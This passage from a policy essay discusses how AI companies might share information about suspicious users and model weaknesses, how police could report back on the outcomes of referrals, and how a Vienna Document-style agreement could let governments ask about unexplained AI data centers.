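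Companies can also warn each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. Sharing the names of suspicious users would be a bigger step. Technology companies already do something similar through Lantern, a program begun in 2023 to exchange signals about accounts that may be exploiting children. A comparable system for violence would make it harder for a banned user to start again on another service, but it would also spread mistakes. If four companies ban someone because a fifth did, a police officer may mistake one judgment for five independent ones. Companies should therefore share the evidence behind a ban, and each company that receives it should review it separately.

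Police also need to tell companies what came of their referrals. They cannot reveal everything about a case, but even a yearly count of how many referrals led to a weapon, a charge or nothing would help companies judge their referral thresholds.

Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity and should get an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation on 11 February 2022, and Russia did not reply. Its silence was weak evidence of intent, because governments refuse such requests for many reasons, but asking took almost no effort and did not require an accusation. Governments have no comparable duty to explain their AI programs. A similar agreement for AI would let a government ask about an unexplained data center before considering harsher measures.
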